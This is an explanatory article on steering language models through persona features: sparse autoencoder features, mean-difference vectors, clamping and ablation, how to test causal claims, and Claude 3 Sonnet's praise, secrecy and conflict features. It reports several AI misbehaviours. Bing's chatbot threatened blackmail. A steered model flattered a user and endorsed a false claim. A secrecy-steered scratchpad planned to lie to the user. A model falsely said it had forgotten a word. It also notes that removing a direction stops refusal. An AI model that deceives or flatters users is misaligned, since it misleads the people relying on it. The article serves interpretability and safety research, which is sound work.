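# Steering Language Models Through Persona Features: Sycophancy, Secrecy and Sarcasm

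## What it means to steer a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. For each piece of text it processes, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Steering a model means changing its activations while it runs, so that it continues writing from the changed values. The prompt and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same.

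Researchers can make a model's answers flattering, secretive or sarcastic by pushing its activations. One motive is practical, since a chatbot's personality can change without its makers intending it. *Persona vectors* (2025), an article from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 adopted an alter ego that declared love for users and threatened blackmail. The other motive is scientific. If strengthening some internal pattern reliably makes a model flatter people, that is evidence that the pattern causes flattery. It doesn't establish whether the model is disposed to flatter when nobody interferes, which is a harder question.

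### From text to activations

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how it gets from a token to a prediction. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks (80 in Meta's Llama 3 70B), each with two layers. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

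The layers do not replace the vector they receive. Each one adds its result to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_{\ell} + \text{output of layer } \ell$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and often cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) for the term. Its value for one token at one layer is the activation that most steering experiments measure and change. In current models, this activation is usually a list of several thousand numbers.

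Steering depends on this design. Whatever an experimenter adds at layer 15 stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so all the later layers receive it as input. The change also spreads to later tokens, by the same route as ordinary information. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". An attention layer carries information about "Michael" to the token "Jordan", where MLP layers combine the two and retrieve the association with basketball. Attention then carries that association to the final token, where the model makes its prediction.

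### Why a trait might be a direction

An activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. To find how far an activation $h$ extends along some direction in that space, one takes its dot product with a vector $\hat{v}$ of length 1 that points that way:

$$p = h \cdot \hat{v}$$

Geometrically, this drops a perpendicular from the point onto the line. The number $p$ is useful only if the direction means something, and older work on word vectors suggests that some directions do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts that researchers working with word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, found that the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

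*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the general form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, according to which neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. It pairs this with the superposition hypothesis, which explains how models could represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions, as they seem to do. A high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, and the hypothesis is that networks use these to represent concepts. Such directions overlap a little, so pushing an activation along one also moves it slightly along others.

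Both remain hypotheses. For character traits, steering is one of the main tests. If sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) corresponds to a direction, adding more of that direction should make answers more sycophantic.

### The Assistant as one character among many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why a network that only predicts text would have a use for a direction that stands for flattery. During pre-training a model learns to continue novels, news articles, forum threads and other text, and to do that well it has to represent the people in them. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. The model continues the story with David giving a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of his motives. They call the characters that a model has learned to write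 in this way personas.

Next, in post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it until the Assistant's lines are the kind they want. On this account, the Assistant is one more character, and the model writes its lines with much the same machinery it would use for David's, so the Assistant's flattery need not have its own representation. Marks and colleagues point to internal patterns that are strong when the model processes texts in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic, and that produce the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers inject them.

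In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. They had the model play several hundred roles, computed an average activation for each, and looked for the main axes along which the roles differ. The axes were nearly identical in the versions before and after post-training, but both versions were processing text that the post-trained one had written, which weakens the comparison. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers, and they credit the idea to writers from 2022 onwards.

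### Finding a direction with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, an encoder first computes a strength for each feature $i$ from the activation $x$:

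$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector, and this is the direction that researchers use for steering. Training adjusts all the weights $W$, $d$ and $b$ to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

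$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents training from avoiding the penalty by making every strength tiny and every decoder vector long, which would not make the SAE any sparser.

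The largest of their SAEs had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% as reconstruction error, which matters below. Other SAEs enforce sparsity by limiting the number of active features per token. The one that *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used on Llama 3.1 8B allows 64 out of about 131,000.

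Nothing in this training refers to sycophancy or any other trait, so researchers name each feature afterwards, mainly by reading the texts on which it is strongest. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong or too broad. A persona feature is one they have linked to a character or character trait. A model's computation can also be split up without SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons already in the MLP layers form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

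### Finding a direction by subtracting averages

The other method starts from a trait that somebody has chosen. The researcher collects a set $S^+$ of responses that show the trait and a set $S^-$ of responses that do not, averages the activations at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of each response $y$ to get $\bar{a}_\ell(y)$, and subtracts one group's mean from the other's:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{y \in S^+} \bar{a}_\ell(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{y \in S^-} \bar{a}_\ell(y)$$

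When the trait is a character trait, the result is called a persona vector. Anthropic's procedure automates nearly all of this process. Given a trait's name and description, a language model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study then answers questions under both prompts. For a "strategic planner" persona, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) paired an instruction to respond like such a planner with an instruction not to plan or outline.

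Activation steering in this form dates from 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference to its activations on other prompts. Later that year, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs instead of using just one, and applied the method to sycophancy and other behaviours.

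The choice of pairs determines what the vector contains. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and let the two members of a pair differ only in the answer letter, so that everything else would cancel out. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) used 100 questions in which the user states a false belief, each with one written answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. Written answers differ in more than a letter, so if the endorsing ones also tend to be warmer in tone or use more exclamation marks, the vector will include those differences too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives this as its reason for not treating such a direction as a direct measure of the behaviour.

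Templeton and colleagues made a rough comparison of the two methods. In two of seven cases a mean-difference vector steered about as well as the SAE feature, and in the other five only the feature gave useful results. This is weak evidence for the feature, because they chose cases where steering with it already worked and built most of the mean-difference vectors from only one or two examples on each side. They thought the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples. An SAE might also find a trait that nobody thought to look for, which the mean-difference method cannot do.

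### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the vector to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The vector $v$ can be a persona vector or an SAE decoder vector; *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy, uses the latter. The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the lengths of $v$ and the activations, so *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* had to set it separately for each family of models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, state the strength relative to the typical length of an activation in the layer they steer, which makes results easier to compare. Lu and colleagues scale their vectors in the same way. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made the text worse,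 according to both human readers and GPT-4, which limits how large $\alpha$ can usefully be.

Clamping applies to SAE features. The experimenter fixes the strength of feature $i$ at a chosen value $c$, whatever the text would have made it. Templeton and colleagues did this by splitting the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error it leaves, $x = \hat{x} + e$. They changed one strength in the reconstruction and put the error back untouched. Everything else cancels, which leaves

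$$x' = x + \left(c - f_i(x)\right) d_i$$

So clamping adds an amount that varies from token to token. Keeping the error matters because the SAE misses up to about a third of the variance. Running the model on the reconstruction alone would discard that variance, and an experimenter could not tell the effect of losing it from the effect of the feature.

They give $c$ in multiples of the highest strength the feature reached on the SAE's training data, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting results usually required values outside the observed range. They guess that this is because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, while clamping changes only that feature. Around ±100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

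Ablation removes something. For an SAE feature it is the same as clamping to zero, $x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$. For a direction, the experimenter subtracts the activation's projection onto it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

The two removals can differ in size even when $\hat{v}$ points along $d_i$, because the encoder's estimate of a feature's strength is not the projection onto its decoder vector. Removal can also disrupt the model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that an activation may not be meaningful once its component along a direction is set to zero, and one model in that study produced nonsense.

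Experimenters also choose where to intervene, and they choose differently:

| Study | Operation | Layers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | clamp an SAE feature | middle layer | all, including the prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | add a decoder vector | middle layer | all |
| Lu and colleagues | add a mean-difference vector | a middle layer | all |
| Panickssery and colleagues | add a mean-difference vector | layer 13 (Llama 2 7B) | all after the prompt |
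| *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* | add a mean-difference vector | layers 19 to 21 | last token only |

Some evidence supports the preference for middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and, in the smaller of their two models, got the largest effects at and around the 13th. Which tokens to steer is less settled. Steering all of them changes how the model processes the user's question as well as how it answers, while steering only those after the prompt changes just how it answers.

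Researchers usually ablate a direction at every token, but the choice of layers can make a large difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites experiments by Soligo and colleagues on a model with emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Removing a mean-difference direction at layer 24 reduced this to 4%, and removing the same direction at every layer reduced it to 0.25%, probably because later layers add some of the direction back when it is removed only at layer 24.

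Clamping a feature can change the activation far more than ablating it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a flattery feature has an observed maximum of 8 and a strength of 1 on the current token. Its decoder vector has length 1, and the activation has length 100. Clamping the feature to 5 times its maximum sets it to 40, which adds 39 units, or 39% of the activation's length. Ablating the feature removes 1 unit, or 1%. Clamping it to −5 times the maximum subtracts 41 units and leaves it at −40, a value the encoder can never produce, whereas ablation sets it to 0. Clamping it to 100 times the maximum would add 799 units, about eight times the activation's length, and the model would be unlikely to still write coherent text.

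Amplifying a feature to 40 shows what the model does with far more of it than any text in the SAE's training data produced, while ablating it shows what the ordinary amount contributes. A feature could make a model gush at 40 but have no noticeable effect on its everyday politeness at 1, and an experimenter who only amplified the feature would miss this.

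## How an experiment can show that a feature causes a behaviour

Amplifying a flattery feature and ablating it test different claims. Research on steering involves five main claims about a feature and a behaviour, and each needs its own kind of experiment:

| | Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature is active when the behaviour occurs | Record activations and change nothing |
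| Sufficiency | Adding the feature can produce the behaviour | Amplify the feature |
| Specificity | Equally large pushes along other directions do not produce it | Amplify random and unrelated directions too |
| Necessity | The behaviour depends on the feature when it arises naturally | Ablate the feature, or steer it down, on prompts where the behaviour occurs |
| Disposition | The model tends to show the behaviour when nobody intervenes | Record behaviour and feature across many ordinary situations |

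The claims are roughly in order of strength, though a feature can pass one test and fail another higher up the table. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Observation is the lowest rung and intervention is the next, and evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. They add that an intervention gives evidence only about the specific change made and the prompts tested. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse requests, that doesn't show that the model normally refuses through those activations.

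### Observing the feature

Suppose a feature is strong whenever a model flatters someone. The feature might cause the flattery, or it might respond to something that often comes with flattery, such as a user's obvious pride in a poem. A concept in an earlier layer could also cause both the feature and the flattery.

In *Position*, a critique of research on misaligned AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with deception. They tested two probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on honest text that looks deceptive, including open sarcasm, a medieval peasant character with false beliefs, and deceptive lines the model was told to recite or translate. The probes often classified this text as deceptive.

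Observation is still useful, because a feature that stays at zero while the model flatters cannot be causing the flattery. But it is a poor way to predict what steering will do, and some directions predict a behaviour without controlling it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the distance separating activations for positive and negative examples and how well the vector steered. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports a similar result for SAE features. The features whose activity had risen most during harmful fine-tuning steered no better than the other candidates.

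### Amplifying it

Experimenters therefore have to try a range of steering strengths, called a sweep. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looks for a steady change in a consistent direction. As the strength rises, the model should more often abandon a correct answer under pressure, and steering the other way should make this rarer. An effect that appears at one strength and vanishes at the next suggests that steering is disrupting the model rather than controlling the behaviour.

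A sweep needs an upper limit, because strong steering garbles the text. Wang and colleagues use the strongest setting at which at most 10% of answers are incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* uses the same limit but picks the strength within it that gives the most misaligned answers. Picking the best of several strengths favours lucky results, so any comparison direction should get the same sweep. The measured rate also depends on whether researchers count garbled answers. If 54 of 100 answers are flattering, 36 are not and 10 are garbled, the rate of flattery is 54% of all answers but 60% of the coherent ones.

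Even coherent answers can come from activations far outside the model's normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested vectors for tasks rather than traits. The tasks were putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. For each task, they measured how much the activation at the steered layer differed between prompts with correct examples and prompts with scrambled ones. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

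For comparison, the researchers replaced the activation at that layer and every later layer with the one from the correct prompt. The full-length vectors had 54% and 82% of the effect of this replacement. When the vectors were scaled down to the natural length, their effect fell to 0.7% and 1.7% of the replacement's.

The directions might still matter in normal processing. Inserting the correct prompt's activation at that layer alone also did almost nothing, so perhaps no natural-sized change at a single layer is enough. But amplification can evidently succeed without recreating the activation the model would normally have there. A sweep of strengths that includes the natural size would reveal this with little extra work.

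### Comparing it with other directions

Steering a model strongly in almost any direction changes its behaviour somewhat. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and compared each chosen vector with 20 random ones of the same size. In one model, all three chosen vectors scored within or near the range of the random ones. Without that comparison, the changes in score could have been mistaken for the effect of a pneumonia direction.

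The number of random directions limits what the comparison can show. If $k$ out of $N$ random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used 320 directions of each of three kinds to test an anti-sycophancy vector in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

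They also replaced equal length with a different standard of fairness. Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues adjusted each vector's strength until it had the same average effect on the model's next-token probabilities for neutral prompts. They measured this effect as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

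$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The anti-sycophancy vector shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers by 4.23 on average, on a log-odds scale. The comparison directions did as follows:

| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of effect | Directions that beat 4.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
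| Random, within the eight dimensions where activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Made like the real vector, but with a coin toss deciding which answer in each pair counts as positive | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The vector met the threshold of 0.01 against the first two groups but missed it against the coin-toss group (p = 0.016). This failure is less damaging than it looks, because tossing coins still left many vectors pointing roughly the same way as the original. The four that beat it had cosine similarities to it of between 0.80 and 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. Purely random vectors have the opposite weakness. In $d$ dimensions, their cosine similarity to any given direction is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which here is about 0.014, so they provide little evidence about directions that resemble the chosen one. The vector's effect also varied a lot between test items, which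 the average hid. On at least seven of the 128 items, it shifted the preference by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction.

Comparing a direction with meaningful but unrelated directions is a stricter test than comparing it with random ones. In the Llama model that Shih and colleagues studied, the translation vector produced 82% of the reference effect, while the alternatives produced at most 9%. In Qwen, the past-tense vector produced 54%, a random vector of equal length produced 18%, and a vector for a different task produced more than 60%. If the past-tense vector had been tested only against random vectors, its effect would have looked specific. When the direction under test is an SAE feature, other SAE features are a natural comparison, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* used a random sample of them.

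A vector can also be too broad. The sycophancy direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) captured agreement in general, so using it to reduce sycophancy could also make the model agree less with users who were right. By contrast, one of the directions in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) changed agreement with false claims but barely affected agreement with true ones. Researchers need prompts on which the user is right to distinguish these two cases, because a comparison with random vectors would not reveal the difference.

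Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" in another sense. They call a feature specific if the concept is reliably present in the text whenever the feature is active, so their term describes an association between the feature and the concept.

### Ablating it

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. It can test whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour or necessary to maintain it, and neither implies the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two simple circuits to explain why adding a component and removing it can give different results.

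Suppose a model flatters if feature A or feature B is strong. Adding A to a neutral answer produces flattery, so A is sufficient. Removing A from a flattering answer changes nothing if B is also strong, so A is not necessary. Now suppose the model flatters only if both are strong. Removing either one stops the flattery, but adding A alone has no effect. An experiment that only removed features would miss A's role in the first model, and one that only added them would miss it in the second.

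Real models seem to contain structures like the first. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little until something disrupts the component that normally does the job. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the original component greatly understated its importance.

Sycophancy may have more than one internal cause. According to *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), flattery from the user and pressure from a group's agreement shift a model's activations along different directions, though both can lead to sycophantic answers. Ablating one direction might therefore stop one kind of sycophancy and leave the other. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found a similar limitation for misalignment. In two of its four models, amplifying one feature induced misaligned answers better than amplifying any other,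 but steering that feature down did not suppress them across the different kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

To test whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, an experimenter needs prompts that often produce that behaviour. If only 2% of answers contain flattery, ablating even a crucial feature can lower the rate by at most 2 percentage points.

Steering down, or subtracting a feature's vector, is also a weaker test than it seems. Subtracting a large multiple of a flattery vector could make a model rude, which would reduce flattery even if the vector had nothing to do with the original cause. The result helps show whether the feature was necessary for the flattery only if the subtraction brings the feature from a naturally high value down to a normal one, not far below it.

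Gupta and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues' 2024 study of refusal as a good example of how to do this. Arditi and colleagues found a candidate direction in several models, predicted that removing it would stop the models from refusing harmful requests, and confirmed the prediction. They also checked that the models' scores on general ability tests changed little. This check matters for sycophancy too, because a model that has lost some of its knowledge will agree with more false claims for that reason alone.

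### Prompts and positions

With thousands of dimensions and perhaps a hundred example pairs, some direction will nearly always separate the two groups, even if the labels are meaningless. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) argues that sycophancy studies with example sets of the usual size need a control for this overfitting. At a minimum, researchers should choose the direction, layer and strength using one set of prompts and report results on another.

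Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank features, to pick the ten strongest from 1,000 candidates and to measure how well those ten steered the model. Reusing the prompts probably inflated their figures, but it can hardly explain effects this large, and they also tested steering with these features on a broader set of prompts.

Steering at different tokens can help to identify what a vector does. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested its sycophancy vector with questions that offered "Agree" as one of two options. A vector could raise the score on these questions just by making the model more likely to choose the word "Agree" or its position in the list. The paper therefore compared steering at every token, only at the prompt's tokens and only at the answer's tokens, and also reversed the order of the options.

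Multiple-choice questions and free-form answers can give opposite results. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, re-tested the sycophancy vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for two Llama 2 models. Adding the vectors made the models slightly less likely to choose the sycophantic option on multiple-choice questions, but more sycophantic in their free-form answers. Free-form answers are closer to what people mean by sycophancy, but someone has to grade them.

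### Graders and their errors

Most studies have another language model grade the answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, for instance, the grader gives each answer a sycophancy score from 0 to 100 and a coherence score.

Small choices in grading can change the results a lot. Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers with different grader models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as misaligned. The share of answers graded as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticise grading prompts that contain leading phrases, such as a remark that the answer might be harmful.

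Steering adds a further risk, because it can change the grader's error rate. Let $p$ be the true share of flattering answers, $t$ the share of these that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as flattering. The grader then reports a rate of

$$r = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If steering changes $p$ but not $t$ or $f$, the reported change is the true change multiplied by $t - f$, so an imperfect grader only understates the effect. But suppose steering makes honest answers warmer in tone, which raises $f$ from 2% to 12%. If $p$ stays at 10%, the reported rate of flattery would rise by nine percentage points with no real increase.

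Researchers usually check a grader by comparing it with human readers, and results vary. Gao and colleagues had people score 180 of their 918 answers, and the human scores correlated at 0.93 with those from their panel of three grader models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* uses a grader that agreed with two people on 91% and 93% of answers in an earlier study. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic grader with three human raters and found it too inaccurate to rely on. Agreement of 91% is enough to trust a jump of 50 points but not one of 3. The human sample also needs to include steered answers, because $f$ may have changed for those.

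### An invented example

Suppose that researchers test a flattery vector on new prompts and get these results. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| No steering | 10% |
| Trait vector added | 60% |
| Random vectors of equal length added | 15% |
| Trait direction ablated | 9% |

The rise from 10% to 60% supports sufficiency, provided that the answers are coherent and the grader is sound. Random vectors raise the rate to only 15% on average, so most of the effect depends on the vector's direction. This supports specificity, at least against random vectors, but the case would be weaker if one random vector in ten had reached 60%. The researchers also haven't tried a vector for general warmth or for agreement, either of which might raise the rate as much.

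The ablation result gives no real support to the claim that the direction is necessary for flattery. With 500 answers in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 2.6, so ablation may have removed almost half of the natural flattery or none of it. The researchers would need about 13,500 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of one point, and detecting one would show only that the direction accounts for a tenth of the flattery. The rest could come from other pathways, or the direction could matter more than it appears to because backups compensate when it is ablated. If ablation had reduced the rate to 2%, and ablating random directions had left it near 10%, there would be good evidence that the direction is necessary on these prompts.

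The table doesn't show whether the direction is associated with the behaviour, because nobody recorded how active the direction was during the unsteered answers. This would be worth measuring, since low activity would explain why ablation changed so little.

Only the unsteered rate of 10% is evidence of the model's disposition to flatter. The model flatters in about one answer in ten on prompts like these, and this would be true whether the steered rate were 20% or 100%.

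### What a disposition is

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, without intervention, across relevant situations. Fragile things break under the knocks of ordinary use, so a steel bar isn't fragile just because enough force will break it.

In symbols, let $P(B \mid s)$ be the probability that a model shows behaviour $B$ in situation $s$. Amplification measures a different quantity,

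$$P\left(B \mid do(h \to h + \alpha v),\, s\right)$$

where $do$ is Pearl's notation for an intervention, here the addition of $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$. This probability can be close to 1 in every situation while $P(B \mid s)$ is close to 0. An experimenter can exploit the representation of flattery that a model uses for fictional characters, whether or not the assistant ever flatters anyone. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about their features for lying, warning that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

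A disposition can also depend heavily on the situation. The model in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was framed casually, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it was framed for an expert. A researcher who tried only one of these framings would have called the model either extremely sycophantic or hardly sycophantic. It seems better to say that the model is disposed to agree in casual conversation, and to make no claim about untested situations.

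Behavioural tests can show that a model has a disposition without examining its internals. To connect that disposition to a feature, researchers need to record when the feature becomes active in ordinary use, check that the behaviour follows, and ablate the feature in those same situations. The feature's activity might also reveal a tendency that the tests missed. Wang and colleagues found that a feature for a toxic persona became more active when only 5% of a model's fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. This could be an early sign of a disposition that their 44 prompts were too few to expose, or the feature could have been too weakly active to affect the model's behaviour.

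## Demonstrations on one model: praise, sarcasm and secrecy features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published the experiments that made steering with persona features widely known. Researchers had already steered models with mean-difference vectors and trained SAEs on smaller models. Anthropic's previous attempt used a toy model with a single layer. The new study used Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product released eleven weeks earlier, and Anthropic announced the work as the first detailed look inside a modern production model. Sonnet is now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but its examples still shape how people talk about persona features.

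In the most famous example, the researchers clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum activation, and the model said that it was the bridge. Anthropic briefly put a version of the steered model online, and Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, set out to reproduce it with an open model. The features for praise, secrecy and inner conflict got less attention, but they are closer to what people mean by a persona.

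### How the researchers found the features

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The label 1M/847723, for example, means feature 847723 in the 1-million-feature SAE. There were too many features to read through, so the researchers usually wrote a prompt that expressed the concept they wanted and listed the features that activated most strongly on it.

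The top features in such a list are often useless, because many respond to punctuation, syntax or a particular word. The researchers therefore used several prompts about the same concept and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They often added negative prompts, which were similar but lacked the concept, and discarded any feature active on those. For example, to find features related to the model's representation of itself, they asked the model how it felt and what was going on in its head, then removed the features that also responded to a question about the weather. A Claude model sometimes wrote the prompts. Claude also wrote a short description of each feature, which made the lists quicker to search.

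This method selects features that respond to a concept, but the model may not use those features much. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature, one at a time, on two prompts unrelated to character traits. The correlation between how active a feature was and the effect of ablating it was only 0.12. Two prompts are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that the feature most active on flattering text is the one that produces flattery.

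The table lists the five features that matter most here, with examples of the text on which Templeton and colleagues found them strongest.

| Feature | Text that activates it | Clamped to |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise (1M/847723) | Extravagant compliments, often to a ruler or master, such as a toast to the Emperor Nero | 5× maximum |
| Secrecy or discreetness (1M/268551) | Black-ops missions, pseudonymous donations, secret court orders | 5× maximum |
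| Internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095) | People who feel torn or find themselves in a quandary | 2× maximum |
| Dialogue speakers and assistants (1M/80091) | Transcripts with labelled speakers, such as a host, a secretary or a game character | −2× maximum |
| Sarcastic praise (34M/19415708) | Mock compliments, many from online comments, such as one about a brain so big it sticks out of the ears | No result reported |

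Many of these examples look like film dialogue or forum posts. The SAEs' training data contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so the features were learned from flattery and secrecy among people, many of them fictional. The features still affected the assistant, which fits the idea that a model writes the assistant's lines using the same mechanisms it uses for other characters.

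### What clamping them did

The researchers tested the praise feature with a message from a user who claimed to have come up with the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model politely told the user that they hadn't invented the saying, which it described as well known and dating back to at least the 1800s. With the feature set to 5 times its maximum, the model called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius", and said it was humbled to be in their presence.

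The steered answer flattered the user and accepted the false claim, so it was sycophantic in both senses. Its tone closely matches that of the texts that activate the feature, in which people grovel before emperors. Chatbot users usually encounter milder sycophancy, such as too much enthusiasm for a mediocre business plan. One exchange can't show whether the same feature contributes to this milder kind.

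For the secrecy feature, the model had a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning before it answered. With the feature set to 5 times the maximum, that reasoning included a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. Lying goes somewhat beyond secrecy. Someone can donate under a pseudonym without harmfully deceiving anyone, and a court can keep an order secret without lying. Perhaps the feature also covers deception, or perhaps very strong secrecy takes the form of lying in a conversation with one other person. Anthropic has since steered concealment features in newer models in its safety audits.

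The internal-conflict experiment is more informative because it began with a false statement that the model made without any steering. The researchers asked it to forget a word. A transformer can't do this, since the word stays in the text, where the attention layers can still access it, but the model consistently replied that it had. Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for internal conflict was active just before this reply. When they clamped it at that point to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and wrote that it could not really forget things. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty (1M/560566) also produced a truthful answer.

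The conflict feature was already active when the model gave its false answer, so its ordinary strength was evidently not enough to prevent one. The researchers report only what happened when they raised the feature's activity. They would have needed to ablate it to find out whether its ordinary activity had any influence. The results therefore don't establish that the model felt torn about lying and that steering resolved the conflict. Steering with the honesty feature also produced a truthful answer, so there was more than one way to get one. Without a test of unrelated features, it is hard to say how many other ways there were.

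The feature for dialogue and assistants is active on a wide range of prompts in Claude's chat format. The researchers speculated that it is important in representing the assistant persona, and steered it down to check. Unsteered, the model answered "Who are you?" by introducing itself as an AI made by Anthropic. With the feature at −2 times its maximum, it answered, "I am a person who is here to help you." The steered model still offered to help, so perhaps only part of the persona was gone. Steering the feature this far down is also a different test from ablating it.

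The study introduces a sarcastic praise feature alongside the sycophantic one and says "these features are causal", but it gives a steering example only for the sycophantic feature. The appendix describes the sarcastic feature as "Insincere or sarcastic praise" but doesn't report its effects. So the study shows that Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responds to sarcastic compliments, but not that the feature could make the model sarcastic. Evidence on steering with sarcasm features came later, from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

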